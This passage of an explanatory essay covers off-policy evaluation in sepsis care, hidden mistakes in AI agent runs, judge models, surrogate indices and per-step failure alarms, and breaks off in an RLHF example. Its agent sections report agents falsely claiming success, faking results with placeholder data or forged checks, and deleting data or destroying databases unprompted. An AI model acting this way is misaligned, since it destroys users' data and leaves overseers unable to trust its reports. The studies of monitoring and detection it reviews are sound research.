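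*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) reports no off-policy estimates for its sepsis policy, on the grounds that a policy of withholding treatment from every critical patient could score very well. The doctors' records contain almost no untreated critical patients, so the estimate barely reflects the deaths that such a policy would cause.

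### From estimates to trials

The AI Clinician's developers went on to test it in hospitals. According to a description on the website Syfrah, off-duty doctors first reviewed its advice on past patient data, and a second study would run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants for the second study, in which senior doctors evaluate the system. A study of that size can reveal dangerous recommendations and show whether doctors find the advice sensible, but it is far too small to show whether fewer patients die.

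Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained a rule for when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did, and the median norepinephrine dose when it was started would have been 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Weighted importance sampling gave a better estimated result for the rule than for the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were also 19% lower when the doctors' decisions had been similar to the rule's. If 41% of patients would otherwise die, as in these hospitals, that is about 5 fewer deaths per 100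 patients.

The study examined a simpler decision than the AI Clinician's and included several checks for hidden factors. But the shares of patients treated imply that the rule and the doctors agreed on whether to give vasopressin for at most 44% of patients, and on when to give it for even fewer. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the estimated benefit is larger than randomised trials suggest. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 5% lower, with a plausible range from 13% lower to 4% higher.

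A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin directly. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine with waiting until they reach 0.4. Hospitals switched between the two recommendations at random, so a patient's severity could not determine which recommendation the doctors received. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days among 3,959 patients in 13 hospitals.

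In a trial this large, with equal groups and independent patients, chance alone would rarely produce a difference in mortality of more than about 3 points. Patients in the same hospital resemble one another, which widens that margin, and doctors were free to ignore the recommendation, which would shrink any real effect. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general gain of 5 points from starting earlier. The trial didn't test the learned rule, which also uses the patient's blood tests and organ function. The rule may still help if it picks the right patients, but the records aren't enough to establish whether it does.

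A trial of the broader choice between fluids and vasopressors, which the AI Clinician also makes, had a similar result. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) reviews the trial, which compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors in 1,000 patients. Both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in the first 90. If neither strategy is better on average, a learned policy can only improve on them by identifying which patients need each one, and a wrong or incomplete description of the patient does the most damage to that task.

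### When an estimate deserves trust

Off-policy evaluation has worked in easier settings. In *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, Mandel (2017) used importance sampling on old records to choose a policy for selecting content in an educational game. He tested it on 2,000 new players, divided equally among four policies. The chosen policy had the highest average score and was the only one that differed significantly from random selection. Mandel also found the models that best predicted players' behaviour didn't produce the best policies. Predictions kept improving as he raised the number of hidden states from 5 to 20, but the estimated reward peaked at 10.

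Before trusting an estimate, an evaluator should count how many records have more than negligible weight and check whether those records cover unusually short or easy cases. Testing obviously bad policies with the same method also helps, because an estimator that ranks never treating anyone highest can't be trusted on subtler choices. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do and allow more than one action in each state, which makes more of the records usable.

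Developers of software agents can also log the probability of every action and leave some choices to chance. This helps less with language models, because one action can be hundreds of tokens long and each token has its own probability. If the average squared weight is only 1.02 per token, 10,000 records of a 500-token action have an effective sample size of about half a record. A coding agent can usually attempt the task again in a copy of its environment, and fresh runs are then better evidence than the old records.

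## How mistakes stay hidden in the runs of AI agents

Rerunning an agent many times shows how often it fails, but not where it went wrong. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent usually carries on. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

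Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the fullest measurement of this delay so far in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In each of 2,518 agent runs, they looked for the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at that point.

### What counts as a mistake

In most of the runs, the agent types commands into a Linux terminal. Rahman and colleagues call these runs computer use. In the software runs the agent fixes reported problems in real code, and in the science runs it analyses biological data. The software and computer-use runs come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents may have different error rates.

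| Domain | Runs | Average steps in runs with a mistake | Average position of first mistake | Steps from there to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 1,851 | 34.8 | 12.4 | 22 |
| Software | 565 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 10 |
| Science | 102 | 11.7 | 6.6 | 5 |

The averages come from TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs that the researchers selected from the full collection. (The paper's counts don't fully agree, because TRAVERSE has 600 software runs and the collection only 565.)

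A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- It commits the agent to something, so just reading a file never counts.
- It is wrong on what the agent knew at the time, not in hindsight.
- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

A later step can undo the damage, so a run may contain a mistake and still succeed. The second condition excludes choices that were merely unlucky. In the earlier library example, choosing version B cut the success rate from 90% to 30%, but it wouldn't count as a mistake under this definition if nothing the agent had seen favoured A. It would still be the responsible step under other definitions.

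Two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

Hindsight may still have influenced the labels. Many of the software and computer-use runs came with step labels from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators had the reference solution and worked backwards from the failing test. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels, but it is hard to ignore a run's outcome once you know it. In successful runs, the original annotators marked redundant steps and steps that the agent later reversed. If some of those labels remained, part of the measured recovery is from harmless detours rather than mistakes.

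### After the first mistake

Sorting the runs by outcome and by whether they contain a first mistake gives roughly these numbers:

| | First mistake found | None found | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 810 | 1,150 |
| Task failed | 780 | 588 | 1,370 |
| All | 1,122 | 1,400 | 2,518 |

Of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, 69.5% went on to fail the task. Allowing more steps made little difference when Li and colleagues raised the limit from 40 to 150 or more. GPT-5's success rate stayed at 47%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 38% to 42%.

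Recovery looks even rarer if it means correcting every error. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations that required tool use. According to a GPT-5.6 judge, the model later corrected 19% of its wrong steps. Of the runs with at least one wrong step, it corrected every wrong step in only 14%.

Rahman and colleagues had language models read the reasoning that followed each agent's first mistake to see whether the agent noticed it. In 38.5% of the 1,122 runs, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When agents did acknowledge a problem, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

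In 72.6% of the runs, the agent carried on without correcting the mistake. The paper calls the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on the "failure signature", but only 13.7% of the runs show all three. If the three were independent, about 19% of runs would show all three (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726), so they don't tend to occur together.

The 588 failed runs without a first mistake, about 43% of all failures, are harder to explain. Every step in them is labelled correct. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up gradually, with no single turning point, but the labels would look the same if the annotators missed a mistake or if the agent made reasonable attempts and never found a solution.

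### Why the later steps look right

Agents' mistakes cluster. In software, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. This is partly because one mistake leads to the next, and probably also because agents make more mistakes of every kind on hard tasks.

Yet streaks of wrong steps are short, averaging 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use at these rates. In a computer-use run with a mistake, about 7.5 of the roughly 22 steps from the first mistake to the end are wrong. The other two-thirds or so are correct when judged individually, even though they build on earlier mistakes. Someone who samples a few late steps could easily find nothing wrong.

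The last step of a run is even less informative. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if the run ends on a step labelled correct, and they report that 84.1% of failures in software and computer-use runs are silent (one caption gives 83.5%). This figure includes failed runs in which annotators found no mistake, which count as silent automatically. Without those runs, the share is roughly 70% overall, about 40% in software and nearly 80% in computer use.

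The most noticeable mistakes tend to result from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of the first mistakes in runs. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. A language model assigned these categories, and a second model agreed with it only moderately (kappa 0.66), so small differences between categories are unreliable.

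### Feedback matters more than noticing

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. If a coding agent misdiagnoses a bug and edits the wrong function, a failing test shows that the problem remains, and a passing test later confirms the fix. The agent can therefore fix the bug without ever writing that its first diagnosis was wrong. In a terminal task, an error message may show that something broke, but often nothing confirms which fix works.

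Within each domain, agents recovered from mistakes about as often whether or not they noticed them. Software agents recovered 76% of the time in both cases, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling the domains would make noticing look harmful, because agents notice most often in computer use, where they rarely recover either way.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody took the tests away from the software agents to see whether they recovered less often, and the two domains also differ in difficulty. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional.

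### Where longer tasks break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that as tasks got longer, performance fell most steeply where agents had no feedback at all. Its benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200, for example, takes eight. A short task therefore still counts as short if an agent wastes 50 actions on it. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that can't be skipped or by combining several tasks into one.

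The HORIZON study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks. In all four domains, success held steady or declined slowly as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came after only small extensions in web tasks. It came later in operating-system and database tasks, which the project page lists at up to eight levels of extension.

Success rates fell most steeply on the robot tasks. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Five independent tasks with a 93% success rate each would all succeed about 70% of the time, so separate small risks alone cannot explain the drop. One likely reason is that the model wrote its whole plan before a simulator carried it out, so it could not detect a dropped block and pick it up. Combined tasks can also interfere with each other, as when an arm stacking one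 cube knocks over another. The samples were small, with three repeats per setting.

A language-model judge then gave each failed run one main cause. It chose planning errors for 95% of failures in robot tasks, 79% in database tasks, 75% in web tasks and 37% in operating-system tasks. It almost never chose an accumulation of earlier errors. This need not contradict the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found, because a judge that must name one cause will tend to pick the error that led to the others, and both studies find that this is often a bad plan.

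Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by length, so they don't show this directly. The labels are also uncertain, since two experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.61 on a trial set of 40 runs.

### When the agent reports success

A failure is hardest to spot when the agent says that the job is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, it falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of the failures, respectively. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, it did so in 3%. This suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, but only one domain had such a check, and other differences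 between the domains could explain the gap.

Newer and stronger agents still declare success on tasks they have failed. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) analysed 2,980 failures by ten agent configurations, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 45 hard terminal tasks. In 65.4% of these failures, the agent ran its own check, read it as passing and declared success. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful runs and 76.8% of failed ones, so whether an agent ran a check did not help predict whether it had succeeded.

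An agent bases its check on the same reading of the task as its solution, so the check can miss errors in that reading. In one task, the forecast error had to stay below a stated limit. The agent correctly confirmed that its file had the right number of rows, no missing values and sensible figures, but it never calculated the error. In another task, the agent ran a program 100 times to confirm that the output never changed, but it held fixed the one thing that would have changed it. Park works for Turing, a company that sells data for training and evaluating agents, and the tasks were chosen for difficulty, so the 65.4% shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary work.

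Real deployments have similar problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. The system's thousands of tests stopped 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented no new ones. Incidents were best detected by a person reading the output.

### Damage in runs that pass

A correct result can also hide harm done along the way. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark recorded a success.

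Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, so step labels would have missed them. Depending on which of two language models judged the runs, 3 or 14 of the solved runs (about 0.3% or 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. Such actions are rare but serious when an agent has access to real data.

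Some agents faked the result itself, for example by using placeholder data or forging a check. They did this most often in open-ended tasks that had no automatic check. Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour on tasks that none of their five models could solve.

Ordinary tests can also miss less dramatic harm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs on security-focused tasks, such as code that passed its unit tests but lacked required protections. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. For instance, an agent might skip a required identity check but still issue the correct refund.

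### Asking a model to find the mistake

People can't read every step of thousands of long runs, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could check the runs instead. For each run from TRAVERSE, a model either identified the first mistake or reported that there was none. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, computer use | Flawed runs flagged, software | Sound runs flagged, software | Flawed runs flagged, computer use | Sound runs flagged, computer use |
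|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 66% | 39% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 74% | 55% | 84% | 62% |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed runs in either domain. The judges still did much better than chance, since a random guess would be right only about 4% of the time in a run of typical length. They also often came close, with GPT-5.5 within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the software runs. On the much shorter science runs, it identified the exact step 63% of the time.

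Claude Opus 4.6's score in software was low (7%) mainly because it reported no mistake in about two-thirds of the flawed runs. When it did report one, it named the right step 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%.

The judges were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all. Rahman and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best scores were 70% in software and 88% in computer use, but flagging every run would score 68% and 86%, because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the computer-use runs contain a mistake. In software, only GPT-5.5 did better than flagging every run. The average of a judge's accuracy on flawed runs and its accuracy on sound ones was at most 64% in software and 71% in computer use, compared with 50% for guessing.

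Most software runs that contained a mistake still succeeded, so judging a run's outcome is a separate task from finding its mistakes. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested how well newer judges could tell whether long computer-use runs had achieved their goal. GPT-5.5 averaged 68.6% accuracy over successes and failures when it only read a prompt, and 80.9% when it worked as an agent through OpenAI's Codex software.

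Confident wording can mislead judges. When Advani paired a false success with a real one, the best judge identified the false one 64% of the time, with the agent's closing message removed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 83% accurate on tasks it hadn't seen, but its accuracy fell to about 67–70% when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks.

### Training a small model to find mistakes

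Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout. It has four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. They first trained it on written analyses of 1,904 labelled runs, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded it for labelling steps correctly.

Choosing that reward was difficult because over 90% of the steps in the training data are correct. Suppose a run has 30 steps, of which 3 are wrong. A reward for getting all 30 right would almost always be zero, so Scout would learn little from it. A reward that averaged its accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps would give 0.5 for the useless answer that every step is correct. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead:

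step score = share of right steps labelled right × share of wrong steps labelled wrong

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

Labeling every step correct now earns a step score of 1 × 0 = 0 and nothing for the verdict. Labeling every step wrong also earns a step score of 0. An analysis that catches two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags 3 of the 27 correct steps gets a step score of 2/3 × 24/27, or 0.59, and a total reward of 0.71. For a run without mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

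The verdict term helps early in training. Scout writes four analyses of each run, and the training method favours those that score above the group's average. If none of the four caught a real mistake, the step scores would all be zero and the method would have none to favour. With the verdict term, an analysis that at least recognises a flawed run gets 0.3.

Rahman and colleagues report that, on 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. It could still locate mistakes in the science runs, a domain its training did not include.

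They then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, compared with 77.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. Scout's lead over the better Gemini model is about five of 89 tasks on the first benchmark and three of 500 on the second, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. The larger gain came in the domain that supplied most of Scout's training runs. Scout chose by estimating the probability that each finished run was correct, which doesn't require locating the mistake in a failed run.

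## Judging a run before its outcome is known

The small judge Scout scores finished runs. By then, the agent has used its tokens and may have deleted something. To stop a bad run early, or to choose between two policies without waiting a year, an evaluator needs a substitute for the outcome. Common substitutes are a learned estimate of value, an early measurement that usually correlates with the outcome, an alarm that checks every step, and human ratings.

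### Learning a forecast from later forecasts

In 1988 Richard Sutton explained temporal-difference learning with the example of a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather on each day of the week. By Friday the forecaster usually has a good idea of what Saturday will bring, so they can already adjust their method to bring Thursday's forecast closer to Friday's, instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it for every earlier day.

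Temporal-difference learning treats value in the same way, correcting each estimate towards the one that follows it. Write v̂ for the estimated value, r for any reward at this step and α for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1:

error = r + v̂(next situation) − v̂(this situation)

new v̂(this situation) = v̂(this situation) + α × error

If a coding agent's estimated chance of success is 0.80 before a step and 0.50 after it, with no reward yet, the error is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the situation before the step falls to 0.77. At the last step, the actual result replaces the next estimate, and over many runs it changes the estimates for progressively earlier steps.

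Temporal-difference learning judges a situation by the estimated value of the one that follows, which can make better use of the records than waiting for each outcome. Suppose an agent reaches an unfamiliar situation once and moves on to a familiar one, from which 30 of 100 earlier runs succeeded. If this run succeeds, an estimate based only on its outcome would put the unfamiliar situation's chance of success at 100%, while temporal-difference learning moves the estimate towards 30%. The drawback is that each estimate depends on later ones, so if the 30% is wrong, the error spreads to earlier situations.

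### A fall in value as a warning

In the library example, choosing version B cut the value from 0.8 to 0.3. An accurate estimate would fall just as sharply at that step, long before the run failed, as long as the estimator's input includes the version number. Value also falls through bad luck, for instance when a server the agent needs goes down, so a fall shows that the run's prospects have worsened but not that the last action was a mistake.

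*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It scores a prediction made partway through a run by its squared distance from the eventual result, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the run succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The paper proves that, for pass-or-fail tasks, the value function gets the lowest possible average score. In tests on four robot models, predictors trained with temporal differences consistently scored better than those trained directly on the final result.

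The robot's confidence in its next action is a poor substitute for value. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of an arm moving with an empty gripper. If the human demonstrators opened and closed the gripper at random, a policy that copies them will be very unsure which to do, even though the choice doesn't affect success. The action probabilities became useful once the researchers trained a predictor to relate them to the outcomes of whole runs.

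A forecast can also be right on average and give no warning. If 60% of runs succeed, a program that always predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator therefore has to check that the estimates drop in the runs that fail, early enough for someone to act.

The estimates also apply only to the policy that produced the training runs. If an update let the agent recover from choosing B, the old estimator would still rate that choice too low. Rating a situation too high is worse, and this can happen when a new policy reaches situations the old one never encountered, where the estimate is only an extrapolation.

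### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Companies that run websites often have to wait much longer than an agent's developers. They test a change by showing it to a random group of users, usually for a few weeks, but they want to know whether people will still be using the service months later. A surrogate index predicts the late outcome from early measurements. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities with this and similar methods. The usual procedure is:

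1. Fit a model to old records that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements.
2. Run a short experiment and take the same early measurements in both groups.
3. Apply the model to every user and compare the groups' average predictions.

Suppose a streaming service counts new users as active if they use it on at least three days in their first week. A year later, 60% of active users still subscribe, compared with 30% of the others. A redesign raises the share of active users from 50% to 55%. The index, which is the predicted share of new users who will still subscribe after a year, then rises by 1.5 percentage points, from 45% to 46.5%.

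*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. The experiment must assign users fairly, which randomisation ensures. The redesign must affect subscriptions only through the early measurements, so that among equally active users, the design they saw makes no difference to their subscriptions. Early activity must also predict subscriptions in the experiment as it did in the old records. If the redesign gets its extra active days by pestering people with reminders, they may open the app and still cancel.

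In terms of sequential decisions, the index estimates value under the old policy. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change usually breaks the index's main assumption, because the change keeps affecting users after the early measurements end.

The old records can also mislead. People with plenty of free time tend to be active in the first week and to stay subscribed, but a redesign that makes busy people more active doesn't give them free time, so it may not keep them subscribed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case called the surrogate paradox, in which the early measure improves and the late outcome gets worse. This would happen if 900 devoted users watched two more hours a week, while 100 wavering users watched half an hour less and 10 of them canceled. Total viewing would rise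 by 1,750 hours a week, but the service would lose subscribers.

### More ads and less money

Google had this problem with search advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness.

A short test can favour a change that reduces revenue in the long run. As a hypothetical example, suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users' willingness to click declines exponentially towards a level 8% lower, with a time constant of 60 days. After two weeks, revenue is still 3% above its old level, but it falls below that level on about day 54 and eventually settles 3.4% below it.

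Google couldn't measure the change in users' habits just by running the test for longer, because the direct effect of the ads was much larger and shifted with the season and other updates. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore showed both groups the same ads after the test, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. To get an answer before the test ended, they added another comparison. Each day, they showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users who had almost always seen the old one, and compared them with users who had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so they differed only in what they had seen before.

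They tracked ten changes to the ads system in this way and found that clicking habits drifted towards a new level, roughly along exponential curves. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the research paper behind their account, attributes the drift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before, including the quality of the pages the ads led to. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which the researchers say had a positive effect on both users and the business. It also built a better early measure, a model that predicts the long-term effect from ad quality. Each data point for the model came from a study that took about three months.

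### How often early results mislead

The experts who met with Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Their report lists several exceptions:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on it | After a year, they spent more time than the comparison group |
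| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, users were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was above the comparison group's |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

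All four changes affected the quality of what people saw. Early results have been much more reliable for ordinary changes. In 200 Netflix experiments, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), also from Netflix, argues that the benefit of running more short tests outweighs the greater reliability of long ones.

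Two months is still a short time. In a long experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of extra ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have little evidence of how well early measures predict the long-term effects of harmful changes.

A surrogate index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied how to choose customers for an offer. The effect estimated from an index after one month was nearly the same as the effect estimated from actual revenue after 18 months. A policy that aimed for the highest revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

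An early measure is more likely to mislead once developers start to optimise it. If people who return on day 7 tend to stay for 60 days, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 and increase returns that day without increasing the number who stay for 60 days. The index's margin of error doesn't reflect this problem, because it leaves out the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong. For the same reason, it is often much narrower than the margin of error for the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments on the same kind of decisions that the index will inform.

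### Alarms that check every step

An alarm turns a running score, such as estimated value, into a decision to stop or call for help. Its detection delay is the number of steps from the first mistake to the alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it goes off at any point. A more sensitive threshold usually shortens the delay but raises the false alarm rate.

A false alarm rate per step can be misleading, because false alarms add up over a run just as errors do. At 1% per step, independent false alarms would flag 63% of sound 100-step runs. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, which lowers the figure.

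The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of steps. To keep false alarms to at most 5% of 100-step runs, the evaluator allows a 0.05% chance of a false alarm at each step. This works however the steps are related, but the evaluator must know the maximum run length in advance, and the strict threshold delays real alarms.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) set the alarm threshold using whole successful runs. They record the highest alarm score in each run and choose a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest score in any of them. To keep the rate to at most 1% with the same confidence, they need at least 299.

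They also use a test that stays valid no matter when you stop. Imagine a gambler who starts each run with $1 and keeps betting that it will fail, at odds that are fair if the run is going to succeed. Over many successful runs, the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. So at most one successful run in 20 can ever take the gambler to $20, because otherwise someone who always stopped at $20 would average more than $1. An alarm set at $20 therefore goes off in at most 5% of successful runs, even if the runs have no fixed length.

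The best bets follow from the estimated probability of success. If p is the usual success rate and g is the current estimate for this run:

wealth = (1 − g) / g × p / (1 − p)

For an agent that usually succeeds 80% of the time, wealth reaches $20 when its estimated chance of success falls to about 17%. The 5% limit holds only if the estimates are exact, and estimates learned from data aren't. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore calculate wealth at each step but set the threshold using the highest wealth reached in each successful run. On six datasets, their method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives they tested. On one dataset, stopping the flagged runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

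Repeated looks cause the same problem when an analyst compares policies over many runs. Testing at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data gives about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, describes replacing ordinary confidence intervals with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the analyst looks, so the analyst can stop as soon as the answer is clear. His version for estimating a new policy's results from old records is approximate and needs a fairly large sample.

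### A failure predictor for robots

A low false alarm rate doesn't mean that an alarm catches failures, since an alarm that never goes off has a rate of zero. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many failures its alarm catches in time.

VLA-TuG predicts failures from the internal activations of the model that controls the robot. A small network with a memory of earlier steps turns these activations into a failure score and a predicted failure type, such as a missed grasp. It has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the robot model's size, and adds 0.12 milliseconds to a decision that takes 54 milliseconds.

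To train it, the researchers needed to know when each failed run went wrong, so they had the language model Gemini watch the videos and mark the earliest moment when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than that moment. This standard is more lenient than measuring from the first mistake, which may not have been visible on video.

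They then compared four ways of labelling the steps of failed runs. Each score below is the percentage of failures caught early on simulated tasks the predictor hadn't seen in training, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20.

| Steps labelled as failing | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
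| Every step up to the visible failure (later steps left out) | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before it (later steps left out) | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Every step of the run | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before it and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

Labelling the steps after a failure did the most harm when the steps well before it were labelled as sound. Such labels mostly teach a predictor to recognise a failure that has already happened, such as a fallen bowl. The best labels mark even the first step of a failed run as failing, so the predictor learns how often runs fail from each point, which is close to learning value. The choice mattered much less on a smaller benchmark of ten tasks, where labelling every step sometimes did slightly better.

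VLA-TuG beat all the other methods on unseen tasks in four of six settings. With new skills, it scored 39.0, against 30.1 for the strongest learned rival. On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and the rival 25.1, both only a little better than chance. Moving the marked failure times one second later put the rival ahead.

The researchers also chose thresholds to meet two targets at once, for example at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught early. They tried this on 14 splits of the simulated data. In seven, the calibration runs couldn't support both targets, so the method set no threshold. In the other seven, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false alarm target held in five of these seven splits and the detection target in four.

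A simpler method that controls only false alarms met the 20% target in 8 of the 14 splits on familiar tasks and 3 on unseen ones. That comparison is biased in favor of VLA-TuG's method, which had left out the splits that were hardest for it. The simpler method also guarantees the target only on average, and it met that average on familiar tasks, with 19.2% false alarms. On unseen tasks the average rose to 37.2%, so a threshold set on familiar tasks can't be trusted on new ones.

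What an alarm means also depends on how often runs fail. If F is the share of runs that fail, an alarm that meets both targets is right at least this often:

share of alarms that are right ≥ 0.35 × F / (0.35 × F + 0.20 × (1 − F))

About 58% of the simulated runs failed, which guarantees that at least 70% of alarms are for runs that would fail. If only 5% of runs failed, the guarantee would drop to 8%, and most alarms could interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

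### Ratings given before the consequences

For many tasks, the user gives the quickest judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly, and people usually rate an answer before acting on it. Their rating then depends on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can influence that expectation.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers measured how well the customer really did:

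- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature
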